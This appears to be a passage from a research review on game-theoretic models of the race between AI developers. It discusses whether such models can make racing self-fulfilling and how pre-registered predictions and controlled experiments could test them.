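### Can a model make a race more likely?

Arbel and Tokson say the AI race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. A model could help spread such a belief. In the simplest trust game, an official who thinks a rival is 60 percent likely to hold back should hold back too. If a paper about the logic of racing lowered that estimate to 40 percent, the official should race, even though the payoffs had not changed.

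The evidence that race rhetoric affects policy comes from lobbying and official statements, not from formal models, so harm from the models themselves remains hypothetical. An overly reassuring model could also do damage, by persuading a government to hold back while a rival races.

### What a better test would need

A stronger test would be to publish predictions in advance for cases where the models' predictions differ. Suppose a powerful new developer enters the market. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts that existing developers will spend a smaller share of their resources on safety, while Polborn's predicts that they will restrict their AI more tightly. If testing times are falling only because automated tests are improving, the newcomer should not affect them.

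Researchers would also need to choose in advance how to measure safety effort, for example by the share of computing power used for safety or the staff time spent testing each release. Otherwise, if one measure rose and another fell, supporters of either model could claim success.

Experiments could isolate the effect of rivalry. Every participant in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had a rival, so, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, the experiment could not show how much risk people would have taken without one. Tests with language models would first have to check that the models understood the game, because *Humans Are More Diverse* found that rewording the rules could change how a model played.

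A new experiment could give some people a rival and others a fixed target, with the same rewards for speed. If both groups chose the unsafe option equally often, the rewards could explain their behaviour without any race.
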